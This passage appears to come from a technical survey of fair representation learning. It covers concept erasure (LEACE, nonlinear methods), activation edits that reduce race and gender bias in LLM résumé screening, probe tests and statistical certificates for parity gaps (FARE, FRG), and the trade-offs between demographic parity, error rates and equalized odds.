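As with the training penalty on average scores, equal averages do not guarantee equal acceptance rates, and a linear classifier with a threshold can still have a parity gap of almost 1. Suppose 99 per cent of men score 1 and the rest −99, while 99 per cent of women score −1 and the rest 99. Both averages are 0, but a threshold of 0 accepts 99 per cent of men and 1 per cent of women. Belrose and colleagues state that every linear classifier on the edited data satisfies "statistical parity", but they define this as equal average outputs, not equal acceptance rates.

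Equal averages give full independence if both groups' embeddings are normally distributed with the same covariance, because the groups can then differ only in their averages. The closer real embeddings come to this condition, the closer LEACE gets to full independence.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using embeddings from the language model BERT. After the edit, logistic regression could not predict gender better than chance. When they applied a profession classifier trained on the original embeddings to the edited ones, its accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, and its typical gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, but it also raised the gap to 0.158, only about a fifth below the original. The retrained classifier better represents how a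 data consumer would use the embeddings. These figures do not measure the demographic parity gap.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the averages are equal only in the sample used to compute the edit, so the averages may differ slightly among new people. They also note that a fully trained linear probe fails on that sample by construction, so its failure there doesn't show how well the edit works on anyone else.

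They also show that Z can still reveal A among people with the same label. Suppose 70 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women repay, and that men and women with the same repayment record have the same average embedding. The groups' overall averages then differ by

(0.7 − 0.5) × (average of those who repay − average of those who default).

This is zero only if people who repay and people who default have the same average, in which case no linear score can separate them. A producer who wants Z to remain linearly useful therefore cannot equalise the averages both overall and within each label. He and colleagues offer a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each label, which is closer to equalized odds, but the original version is the right one for parity.

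### Nonlinear erasure

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that any practical edit that stops every nonlinear predictor from recovering A will also damage the embedding, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could contain A in encrypted form, and a method that cannot detect A cannot selectively remove it. Several groups have since tried to get as close as possible to stopping these predictors without damaging the embedding.

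In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) learn a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages. They keep the edit linear because a nonlinear one may damage unrelated information, and they call nonlinear erasure largely an open problem. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove A gradually and track how much useful information disappears. Their method, Obliviator, preserved more useful information on embeddings from more capable models, which apparently keep A more separate from other features.

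Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, return to the common objective, with frozen embeddings as X. Their decoder receives Z and A and reconstructs the embedding, and their penalty is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel measure closely related to MMD. With a suitable kernel, it is zero in the population only under independence. They compared their method with Obliviator on the biographies, at similar levels of gender information:

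| Embeddings from | Accuracy of gender probe | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The ranges cover different versions of Obliviator, one of which uses profession labels during erasure. Simai and colleagues did not use those labels, so their advantage is encouraging for producers who do not know the consumers' tasks.

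Simai and colleagues' theorem assumes that Z is independent of A and that the decoder reconstructs every embedding perfectly. Under these assumptions, Z keeps as much information as any representation independent of A could. The theorem does not show that training will make Z independent of A, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training may not reach these ideal conditions. They also assume that an embedding consists of A and other content that is independent of A. If the content worth keeping differs between men and women, as creditworthiness does in the lending example, no encoder can both preserve it perfectly and hide A.

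### Editing race and gender inside a hiring model

Large language models have many layers, each with its own representation of the text, and a developer can edit these representations while the model runs. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried this on models that screened job applicants. They took 111 real résumés from information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, and asked each model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, and they averaged the results across the warnings.

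With simple prompts, the four open models tested had racial gaps in interview rates below 2 percentage points. Adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture made the gaps much larger. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 to 11 points. Three leading commercial models of the time, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had gaps of 6 to 9 points when the company was Meta. Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gaps, but the gaps returned when the prompt also asked for only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

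Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white and female over male applicants. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasoning, even for résumés where changing the name reversed the decision.

To edit the open models, they used a separate set of artificial prompts. At each layer, they computed the average internal activations for, say, Black and white applicants, and took the difference δ. They divided each entry of δ by that entry's standard deviation and rescaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction u. Then, for every word the model processed, they replaced the activation v with

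v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average values of v·u. This sets every applicant's position along u to the same neutral value. They did the same for gender. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint had badly damaged the Gemma-3 models.

After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked on résumés without names, where the only hint of race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Howard, a historically Black university, or Georgetown. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

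The edit does not make the activations independent of race or gender, and in general it does not even equalise the groups' average activations. After an edit along u, the averages still differ by δ − (δ·u)u, which is zero only if u points in the same direction as δ. Dividing δ by the standard deviations usually changes its direction. For example, if δ is (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the edit leaves a difference of (−0.2, 0.6), which a linear probe could use. LEACE would remove this difference, but nonlinear traces could remain. Karvonen and Marks wanted only to neutralise the effect of race and gender on decisions, while leaving the models' general understanding of these concepts largely intact.

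The experiment also measures something narrower than demographic parity among real applicants. Paired applicants had identical résumés except for the signal of race or gender, so the two groups were equally qualified. In a real pool, experience and education may differ between groups, and a model that ignored every name could still select them for interviews at different rates. The results are good evidence that the edit makes these four models' interview decisions less sensitive to race and gender, but they do not bound the parity gap of a new classifier that a consumer trains on the edited activations.

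## Testing and certifying a representation before release

Even if an adversary can barely predict the sensitive attribute A by the end of training, its accuracy gives only a lower bound on the worst parity gap. The producer needs an upper bound to promise consumers or regulators that the gap will stay within a limit. If the adversary's balanced accuracy has fallen to 0.52, for example, the largest possible gap is at least 0.04, but a better adversary might reveal a much larger one.

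Training new models to predict A from the representation can raise the lower bound on the largest parity gap a downstream predictor could have, which can show that the representation is bad. To promise that the gap will stay below some limit, the producer needs a certificate, which is an upper bound that holds with stated confidence for every downstream predictor.

### What the training adversary misses

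In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), an early demonstration on text, Elazar and Goldberg trained encoders until the adversary did no better than chance, but a new classifier could still recover the attributes from the finished representation. *FARE* cites this work among several papers showing that adversarial training often makes a representation look much fairer than it is.

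Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, measured how large the error can be on two artificial datasets. The Swiss roll dataset contains points on rolled-up sheets in three dimensions, with a separate, slightly shifted roll for each group. DSprites contains small black-and-white images of hearts, squares and ellipses, with shape as the sensitive attribute. They trained encoders against an adversary with seven hidden layers, using either the log-loss or the group-normalised loss described earlier. Then they froze each encoder and trained a new network to predict the attribute from fresh codes. The figures are medians of 100 runs.

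| Data | Adversary's loss | Gap found by the training adversary | Gap found by the new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss roll | Log-loss | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Swiss roll | Group-normalised | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| DSprites | Log-loss | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| DSprites | Group-normalised | 0.06 | 0.39 |

On the Swiss roll, a producer who relied on the adversary would have promised a gap of about 0.05, but a consumer could have produced a gap of 0.79 with a new network consisting of the decoder's frozen layers and four ordinary hidden layers on top. The encoder had probably learned to defeat one particular adversary, which it could do by rearranging the information about A without removing it.

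Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. If an encoder is deterministic and never gives two different records the same code, Z carries exactly as much information about A as the original data X does:

I(Z; A) = I(X; A).

Each code stands for one record, so a consumer with enough data and computing power could learn to undo the encoding. The encoder can make A harder to find but cannot remove it. It also cannot reduce the worst parity gap, because relabelling the records leaves the total variation distance unchanged. In the earlier example with 400 weak proxies, a person's group can be identified from the original data about 98 per cent of the time. The largest possible gap would still be about 0.95 after any one-to-one encoding.

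Cerrato and colleagues state their theorem for networks whose activation function, the nonlinear step in each layer, is one-to-one. That condition is too weak, because a layer can also map different records to the same output by giving a feature zero weight. If only finitely many records are possible, as in most census or loan data, merging them takes finely balanced weights that training will rarely produce, so the theorem's conclusion mostly holds. With continuous features, a layer that turns many numbers into fewer can discard information.

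The theorem also does not apply to encoders that add randomness, round their codes to a few values, or use ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative numbers to zero. Even where A remains in Z, real classifiers may fail to detect it if the encoder has moved the two groups' codes very close together.

Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods on six datasets, fitting about 225,000 models. They then tested whether A could be predicted from the representations, using automated machine learning, software that tries many model types and settings and keeps the best. This took another 110,000 fits. They conclude that deterministic encoders that do not round their codes have "serious issues in removing sensitive information" but can look fair at first glance. Earlier papers typically trained a few classifiers on Z, not always with well-chosen settings, so their results are hard to compare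 and probably too favourable.

### How to run a probe test

A sound test with probes, the models trained to predict A from a finished Z, has four steps.

1. Freeze the encoder and generate Z exactly as consumers will receive it. If the encoder is random and consumers get one draw per person, the probes should get one draw too.
2. Use people whose records played no part in training the encoder, and keep some of them aside to score the probes.
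3. Train several types of model, with a proper search over their settings.
4. Score each probe by balanced accuracy, and convert the best score into a gap.

Freezing the encoder lets each probe train to completion on a fixed representation. During adversarial training the encoder keeps changing, so the adversary is always somewhat out of date. The probes also need data from people the encoder was not trained on, because an encoder can hide A well in its training records and less well in others.

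Testing a representation with only one type of model can understate the parity gap, as an experiment in *FARE* shows. On the Heritage Health data, with age as the sensitive attribute, a small neural network trained on one representation had a parity gap of 0.262. The researchers then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half to predict the health outcome and half to predict age. These included larger networks, logistic regression, random forests and decision trees. Some of those trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the original network, so a consumer could exceed the measured gap just by choosing a different kind of model. The classifiers trained to predict age could have even larger gaps.

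Because log-loss neglects small groups, the producer should also weight the groups equally when training a probe, or adjust its threshold afterwards.

The result also needs a margin for chance. Suppose the best of ten probes has a balanced accuracy of 0.56 on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, which is a gap of 0.12. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average over independent people is likely to be from its true value. For a difference between the rates of two groups of n people each, the chance of an overestimate of t or more is at most e^(−nt²), so a permitted error probability of δ gives a margin of

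√(ln(1/δ) / n).

For a single probe and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.055. But the producer tested ten probes on the same people and picked the best, which may have done well by luck. Allowing each probe an error probability of 0.005 keeps the total at 0.05 and raises the margin to 0.073. The producer can then be 95 per cent confident that the largest possible gap is at least 0.047.

This representation fails at a tolerance of 0.04, but the test does not show that it passes at 0.20, however many probes the producer tries.

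### A certificate for three codes

When Z takes only a few values, the best adversary guesses "man" for every code that is more common among men and "woman" for the rest, so the producer does not have to search for it. The only unknown is how common each code is in each group, which the producer can estimate from a sample to within a margin of error.

The three codes in the earlier example allow a gap of at most 0.2. Suppose the producer doesn't know the true probabilities but encodes 1,000 men and 1,000 women whose records it did not use in training, and happens to observe exactly the shares in that example. Three codes allow only three distinct splits into accepted and rejected, each separating one code from the other two. Swapping acceptance and rejection leaves the gap unchanged, and accepting everyone or no one gives a gap of 0.

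Each split has an acceptance rate for men and one for women, which makes six rates to estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given rate is off by t or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nt²). The chance that any of the six is off by that much is therefore at most 12e^(−2nt²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

t = √(ln 240 / 2n) = 0.052 for n = 1,000.

In the worst case, one group's observed rate is too high by 0.052 and the other's is too low by the same amount, so the true gap could exceed the observed gap by 0.105. The certificate is 0.20 + 0.105 = 0.305. With 10,000 people in each group, the certificate falls to 0.233.

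The producer can get a smaller margin from the same data by bounding the difference between the two rates directly, as in the probe test, because both rates are unlikely to be off by the maximum in opposite directions at once. The bound also needs to hold only for the split with the largest true gap, not for all three. The largest observed gap is at least as big as the observed gap for that split, so it is enough that the sample does not understate that split's gap by more than the margin. With both changes, the margin is √(ln 20 / n).

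| People in each group | Six rates bounded separately | Difference bounded for the worst split |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.305 | 0.255 |
| 10,000 | 0.233 | 0.217 |
| 100,000 | 0.210 | 0.205 |

Every number in the table is an upper limit on the parity gap for any bank that works from the codes alone, whatever its task or model. With more data, the limit approaches 0.20 but will not go below it, because 0.20 is the gap in the codes. The producer can guarantee a gap below 0.20 only by changing the encoder.

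### How FARE builds and certifies its codes

*FARE* (Fairness with Restricted Encoders) applies this idea to real data. Its encoder is a decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no tests on people's features to sort them into groups called leaves. Everyone in a leaf gets the same code, which consists of the leaf's median for each numerical feature and its most common value for each categorical one. In one tree with six leaves, for example, everyone over 24 with at least a bachelor's degree and a job in management, business or science got the same code.

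An ordinary tree picks questions that separate positive from negative labels. FARE's tree also tries to keep the groups mixed. In the loan example, let p be the share of people in a leaf who repay and q the share who are women. The tree picks the question that gives the lowest average, over the resulting leaves, of

(1 − γ) × 2p(1 − p) + γ × (0.5 − 2q(1 − q)).

The first part is small when nearly everyone in a leaf has the same label, and the second when the leaf is half men and half women. Suppose half the applicants are women, 60 per cent of all applicants repay, and the tree is choosing between two questions that each divide applicants into equal halves:

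| Question | Repay, in each half | Women, in each half | Score with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% and 40% | 50% and 50% | 0.20 |
| B | 90% and 30% | 20% and 80% | 0.24 |

Question B predicts repayment better, but the tree splits on A. The formula also works when the groups differ in size. The overall share of women is fixed, so the second part has its lowest average when every leaf contains the same share of women, which makes the code independent of sex.

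The certificate comes from rewriting the balanced accuracy of the best adversary as a sum over codes:

Σ (share of people with the code) × max(m / 2M, w / 2W).

Here m and w are the shares of men and women among people with that code, and M and W are their shares of the whole population. For the three codes, with equal numbers of men and women, this is 0.4 × 0.625 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.667 = 0.6, as before.

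The producer knows none of these quantities exactly, so the procedure puts a limit on each in turn:

1. It estimates M and W from the training data. This is safe even though the tree learned from the same people, because the groups' sizes do not depend on the encoder. The permitted error is 0.5 per cent.
2. It estimates m and w for every code from validation data that the tree has not seen, and takes the upper end of an exact confidence interval for each. The permitted error is 4 per cent, divided among the codes.
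3. It uses the test data to estimate how common each code is, and applies Hoeffding's inequality to the resulting average. The permitted error is 0.5 per cent.

If the resulting upper limit on balanced accuracy is S, the certificate is 2S − 1. It holds with 95 per cent confidence and requires no assumptions about the data distribution or the consumer's model.

Because of the second step, rare codes loosen the certificate. If 10 of the 20 people with a code are men, a 95 per cent interval for the men's share runs from 27 to 73 per cent. With 500 men among 1,000 people, it runs from 47 to 53 per cent. A tree with many small leaves therefore gets a loose certificate even if all its leaves are well mixed.

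*FARE* reports the following results for three settings of the tree. The "fair" setting puts nearly all the weight on mixing the groups, requires at least 1,000 people in each leaf, and reserves half the training data for validation. The "accurate" setting puts most of the weight on predicting the label, allows leaves of as few as 10 people, and reserves a tenth of the data. Each cell gives accuracy, the parity gap of a classifier trained for the task, and the certificate.

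| Most codes allowed | Fair | Balanced | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5%, 0.001, 0.028 | 78.6%, 0.029, 0.067 | 78.6%, 0.081, 0.138 |
| 5 | 76.0%, 0.001, 0.035 | 80.0%, 0.057, 0.105 | 79.9%, 0.074, 0.150 |
| 8 | 77.3%, 0.007, 0.041 | 80.0%, 0.057, 0.113 | 80.2%, 0.080, 0.163 |
| 20 | 77.4%, 0.008, 0.072 | 80.3%, 0.045, 0.144 | 81.0%, 0.062, 0.229 |
| 50 | 77.7%, 0.004, 0.082 | 80.5%, 0.049, 0.191 | 81.2%, 0.058, 0.303 |

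With the fair setting and eight codes, the producer can promise that no consumer's gap exceeds 0.041, but accuracy is about four percentage points lower than with the most accurate tree. In the accurate setting, going from 3 to 50 codes lowered the classifier's observed gap from 0.081 to 0.058 but more than doubled the certified bound. Someone who checked only the observed gap would have concluded that the 50 codes were fairer.

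In the experiment with 24 classifiers on Heritage Health, the representation had a certificate of 0.391. All 24 classifiers had gaps below it, including those trained to discriminate. The six-code tree, on US census data, allows only 2⁶ = 64 classifiers, so all of them could be checked, and *FARE* confirms that every one had a gap below the tree's certificate. The classifier trained to predict income from these codes was 75.1 per cent accurate with a gap of 0.005. Always guessing the more common income class would have been 68 per cent accurate.

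Restricting people to a few codes discards some information. The most accurate FARE representations were up to 1.5 percentage points less accurate than the original data on the tasks they were built for. On five new tasks from Heritage Health, FARE always reduced the observed gap to 0.05, which the three competing methods did not, but at looser targets it often lost more accuracy than they did. The certificates of the representations that reached 0.05 ranged from 0.12 to 0.57, so representations with the same small gap on one task can have very different guarantees for other tasks.

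The procedure works for any encoder with finitely many codes, though codes from k-means clustering, which ignores A, had much larger gaps and certificates than the tree's. With more than two groups, the producer certifies every pair and divides the permitted error among the pairs. A producer who builds several encoders and releases the one with the best certificate should also divide the permitted error among the encoders, since the 95 per cent confidence level applies to each certificate separately.

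### Why continuous representations resist certification

Most of the encoders described earlier produce lists of real numbers, so practically everyone gets a different code. The counting argument then gives a useless certificate, because each code in the sample belongs to one man or one woman, so a rule that accepts exactly the codes seen among men has an observed gap of 1.

Suppose an encoder's output is exactly independent of sex and takes 100 equally common codes. In a sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, some codes will be more common in one group by chance, and the largest demographic parity gap that any classifier using the codes could show in that sample will be about 0.18. With 1,000 equally common codes, it will be about 0.52. The certified bound has to be at least as large as this observed gap, even though the true gap is 0.

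A better procedure cannot fully solve this, because Gitiaux and Rangwala prove a limit on what any auditor can learn from a sample. Their proof uses K equally common codes and a coin toss for each code to decide which of the two groups everyone with that code belongs to. A person's code therefore determines their group, and the true worst gap is 1. But the auditor must see someone with a code to learn its group, and can only guess for codes that don't appear in the sample. After a sample of n people, a new person has an unseen code with probability (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, so the largest gap the auditor can expect to demonstrate is 1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ.

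| Codes | Gap found with 10,000 people | Gap found with 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

With a million codes, a producer with 10,000 records would find almost no dependence, but a consumer with 10 million records could separate the groups almost perfectly. Probe tests carry the same risk whenever a consumer has much more data than the producer.

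Gitiaux and Rangwala generalize this by requiring the chi-squared mutual information between Z and X to be finite. This quantity measures how much information Z carries about X, and it counts rare codes more heavily than ordinary mutual information does. It equals K − 1 for a deterministic encoder that uses K codes, and it can be infinite for a one-to-one encoder on continuous data. When it is finite, the average error of a gap estimated from n samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They prove that, for deterministic encoders, the estimate can be reliable for every possible population only if this condition holds, and they conjecture the same for random encoders.

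One suggested way to meet the condition is to add normally distributed random noise to every number in Z. With noise, one person's possible codes overlap with other people's, so the producer can learn something about everyone from a moderate-sized sample. On the Swiss roll, the producer then estimated a gap of 0.08, and the new network found 0.13. On DSprites, the figures were 0.14 and 0.20. Both estimates were much closer to the new network's results than they were without noise, but still too low. The noise also raised the error in reconstructing the original Swiss roll points from their codes to 1.19, from 0.09 or less, but did no such damage on DSprites.

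A finite quantity can still be enormous. If r is the length of the longest code before noise and σ the standard deviation of the noise, the proven limit on the average error is

2 × exp(r² / 2σ²) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁),

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups in the sample. With 10,000 people in each group, r = 1 and σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.30. With σ = 0.1 it has more than 20 digits. In their comparison of accuracy and fairness on census data, Gitiaux and Rangwala used σ = 0.015, for which the limit would fall below 1 only if no code were longer than about 0.04. The good results with small amounts of noise are therefore experimental findings and do not follow from the theorem. The theorem also limits the average error over many samples, and *FARE* objects that such a limit gives no assurance about the one sample a producer has.

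### Testing a continuous representation against one strong adversary

Luo and colleagues' method, FRG (Fair Representation learning with high-confidence Guarantees), provides a usable guarantee on continuous codes but requires an assumption to do so. The producer chooses a tolerance ε for the parity gap and a permitted failure rate δ, and FRG either releases an encoder or reports that it found no solution.

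The method first splits the data into a training set and a final test set, which held 90 and 10 per cent of the data in the experiments. Using only the training set, it searches for an encoder that preserves as much information as possible and is predicted to pass the final test. It then freezes the encoder and trains an adversary, again using only the training set, to predict the sensitive attribute A from the representation Z.

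For the final test, FRG runs the adversary on the held-out people and pairs men with women at random. Each pair contributes the adversary's decision for the man minus its decision for the woman, which is 1, 0 or −1. The average of these differences estimates the adversary's parity gap, and FRG uses Student's t-test to compute a confidence interval for the gap. It releases the encoder only if the whole interval lies within ε of zero.

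Suppose the adversary accepts 53 per cent of the men and 47 per cent of the women in 1,000 pairs. The estimated gap is 0.06, and with δ = 0.1 the t-test interval extends 0.037 to either side, so its upper end is 0.097. FRG would release the encoder at a tolerance of 0.10 but not at 0.08. With Hoeffding's inequality the upper end would be 0.115, and FRG would not release the encoder at either tolerance. Luo and colleagues found Hoeffding's inequality too conservative for their datasets. The t-test is less conservative because it assumes that the average is approximately normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples.

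If the encoder fails, FRG does not try another one on the same held-out people, because a producer who kept trying would eventually find an encoder that passed by luck. This makes the search before the test important, but the search also checks many encoders against the same training data, so its estimates can be overconfident. To compensate, Luo and colleagues multiply the estimated upper limit by a safety factor, normally 2, during the search.

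An experiment on census data illustrates the effect, using a strict tolerance of 0.035 and a permitted failure rate of 1 per cent. FRG never released an encoder with factors up to 1.5. It always released one with a factor of 2, and a classifier trained on the codes ranked a random high earner above a random low earner 59 per cent of the time. It also always released one with factors of 2.25 or more, but that figure fell to 50 per cent, or chance. These last encoders passed the fairness test because their codes were useless for prediction, so a producer should report predictive performance along with the guarantee.

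The main experiments used three datasets:

| Dataset | People | Sensitive attribute | Tolerances tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US census) | 41,000 | Sex | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Heritage Health | 55,000 | Sex | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| Income (California) | 195,000 | Marital status, five categories | 0.16 to 0.48 |

For every tolerance, Luo and colleagues trained FRG and six earlier methods on 20 random training sets, with a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent. A method failed if a downstream classifier's gap exceeded the tolerance on the test data. FRG never exceeded the permitted rate, and it released an encoder at least 90 per cent of the time.

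Most of the earlier methods failed more often than permitted on at least some datasets, and they failed more often at small tolerances and when the downstream task was to predict A itself. FARE was the main exception and rarely exceeded the tolerance. Four methods, including those of Madras and colleagues and of Gupta and colleagues, met the tolerance on validation data but still often failed on test data for the same task. Their formulas for the worst gap were correct, but the estimates used in those formulas came from data already used to fit the encoder.

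Twenty runs are a small sample for checking a failure rate of 10 per cent. A method that failed 20 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of failing in two runs or fewer. A refusal counts as a success under FRG's guarantee, so δ, the permitted failure rate, limits how often the whole procedure releases an unfair encoder. If a producer's data were so poor that FRG refused nine times out of ten, every encoder it released could be unfair without breaking the guarantee. Refusals were rare in these experiments, so the failure rate among released encoders is close to the rate across all runs.

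The weak point is the adversary, because the proof assumes that FRG has found the best possible one, and in practice FRG uses a neural network that may fall short. The confidence interval covers only sampling error in that network's gap, so more held-out data won't reveal what the network missed. If the defeated adversary from the Swiss roll were tested the same way with a million pairs, the upper limit would be about 0.051, although another network found a gap of 0.79. FRG's final adversary should be stronger than the Swiss roll adversary because it trains against a frozen encoder. But the consumers in the experiments were also neural networks, so the low failure rates are weak evidence about a consumer with a much better model or much more data.

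FARE's certificate avoids this assumption by listing every code, but its bound is looser as a result. Luo and colleagues found that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the desired tolerance, and that FARE tended to predict less accurately than FRG at small tolerances. The comparison is somewhat uneven because FARE's certificate holds against any classifier, while FRG's holds only against consumers no better than its adversary. Both also require that the people being judged by consumers come from the same population as the test sample.

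A producer who does not trust the consumers should release a representation with finitely many codes and publish the certificate. If the consumers need continuous codes, the producer can publish an FRG-style limit, but should describe the adversaries used to obtain it and how much data they had.

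## What parity costs in accuracy, error rates and calibration

A certificate limits the parity gap, but a consumer of the representation also needs to know how that limit affects accuracy, error rates and calibration. If men and women repay loans at different rates, a lender cannot approve them at equal rates and also judge every applicant correctly. To achieve parity, it must reject some applicants who would repay from the group with the higher repayment rate, approve some who would default from the other group, or both. Because these errors differ between the groups, parity also conflicts with equalized odds and calibration by group.

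### The lower bound on errors

Suppose 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women would repay a loan, and a bank accepts 45 of each. Even with perfect foresight, the bank has to refuse 15 men who would repay and accept 15 women who would default. Each group's error rate is 0.15, and the two rates add up to 0.30, the difference between the groups' base rates.

Zhao and Gordon prove that no rule with equal acceptance rates can have a smaller sum. For each group, let π be the base rate, p the acceptance rate and e the error rate. The acceptance rate exceeds the base rate by the share of people wrongly accepted minus the share wrongly refused. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least |p − π|. By the triangle inequality,

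|π₀ − π₁| ≤ |π₀ − p₀| + |p₀ − p₁| + |p₁ − π₁| ≤ e₀ + |p₀ − p₁| + e₁,

and therefore

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |π₀ − π₁| − parity gap.

If the bank tolerates a gap of 0.1, for example, it can accept 50 men and 40 women. It then makes at least 10 errors in each group, so the two error rates sum to at least 0.20. Parikh and colleagues also credit the bound for exact parity to *Costs and benefits of fair representation learning* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2019).

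The derivation uses only decisions and labels, so the bound holds whether parity comes from group thresholds, a parity penalty or an independent representation. A bank that sets its own thresholds can allow a larger gap if the errors prove too expensive, but a bank that receives only Z cannot raise its gap above the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z. If that distance is 0.05, any user of Z with these base rates has group error rates that sum to at least 0.25.

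### Which group bears the errors

With perfect foresight, the common acceptance rate determines how the errors fall:

| Acceptance rate | Men's error rate | Women's error rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Any rate between the two base rates gives the minimum sum, and at least one group always has an error rate of 0.15 or more.

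Overall accuracy can hide this effect when one group is small. If 10 per cent of applicants are women, the most accurate parity rule accepts 60 per cent of each group. Its overall error rate is just 0.03, but every error is a loan to a woman who will not repay it.

### How much error parity adds

The bound sets a minimum for the sum of the two groups' error rates, so it does not measure how much error parity adds. In the earlier example with four credit scores, the base rates were 0.67 for men and 0.55 for women, so the bound is 0.12. The most accurate rule without parity had error rates of 0.23 and 0.27, a sum of 0.50. The best parity rule raised the sum to 0.54.

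The extra loss of accuracy was small because the bank changed its decision only for people near the threshold. It accepted 20 more women, each with a 0.4 chance of repaying. Accepting such a woman is wrong 60 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for refusing her, so each change added 0.2 expected errors. More generally, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) relates the loss from a fairness constraint to how closely the label aligns with the sensitive attribute.

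Zhao and Gordon measured how much parity worsened income predictions on US census data, where 31.0 per cent of men and 11.3 per cent of women had high incomes. They trained a network to predict income while training an adversary to predict sex from the network's last hidden layer.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
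| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

A weight of 5 removed five-sixths of the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and reduced the gap by only another 0.004. A producer who tried only the largest weight would have greatly overestimated the accuracy loss needed to achieve a small gap. These gaps are for the network's own income classifier, not for the consumer of the representation whose predictions would have the largest gap.

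### Tasks the producer did not foresee

For one known task, making the representation independent of the protected attribute need not reduce accuracy more than using the best parity rule on the original data. When one representation must serve several tasks, the independence requirement can reduce accuracy more, even if parity would not reduce it on any task separately.

In the earlier example, two binary digits reveal sex only as a pair. Suppose the first records whether a person will repay a loan and the second whether they will stay in a job for a year. Each is true of half the men and half the women, so a lender and an employer could each predict their own outcome perfectly and satisfy parity. But the two outcomes always agree for men and always differ for women, so a representation from which both could be predicted perfectly would reveal everyone's sex.

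The same bound gives the minimum average error rate. The correct answers to the two tasks always agree for men and never for women. If Z is independent of sex, the two groups' error rates in predicting this agreement sum to at least 1. Each such error requires a mistake on at least one task, so the average error rate over the two tasks and two groups is at least 0.25. A producer who releases only the first digit reaches this limit, because the lender can then predict perfectly and the employer can do no better than chance.

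In practice, a producer also loses information by not knowing that someone will need it. Pouget and colleagues included a Heritage Health task whose labels matched those of the training task only half the time, as if the two were unrelated. Classifiers trained on the original data were 78.4 per cent accurate on it, compared with 61.9 per cent for always guessing the more common label. The fair representations did badly on this and other loosely related tasks, but when Pouget and colleagues retrained *FARE* with the task's own labels, it achieved a reasonable balance of accuracy and parity. The earlier poor result therefore arose because the original encoder had discarded information the task needed.

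McNamara and colleagues use the term "cost of mistrust" for the loss relative to a trusted user who has the original data and the sensitive attribute during training. They found that the loss from parity was not too large when factors uncorrelated with the sensitive attribute could predict the label. A producer who does not know the label cannot check whether such factors exist.

### The conflict with equalized odds

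In the loan example with perfect foresight and an acceptance rate of 0.45, the bank treats people with the same repayment outcome differently:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of those who would repay | 45 of 60 (0.75) | 30 of 30 (1.00) |
| Accepted, of those who would default | 0 of 40 (0) | 15 of 70 (0.21) |

A woman who would repay is certain of a loan, while a man who would repay has a three-in-four chance. Equalized odds forbids this.

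No better rule can avoid the conflict. Suppose both groups have the same true positive rate t and the same false positive rate f. A group's acceptance rate is then tπ + f(1 − π), so the two acceptance rates differ by

(t − f)(π₀ − π₁).

When repayment rates differ between groups, a lender can satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds only if people who would default are as likely to get a loan as people who would repay. A lottery that accepts 45 per cent of all applicants meets this condition, but it makes no use of the data. If a representation is independent of group membership, anyone who uses it to make lending decisions that are better than such a lottery therefore violates equalized odds.

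### The conflict with calibration by group

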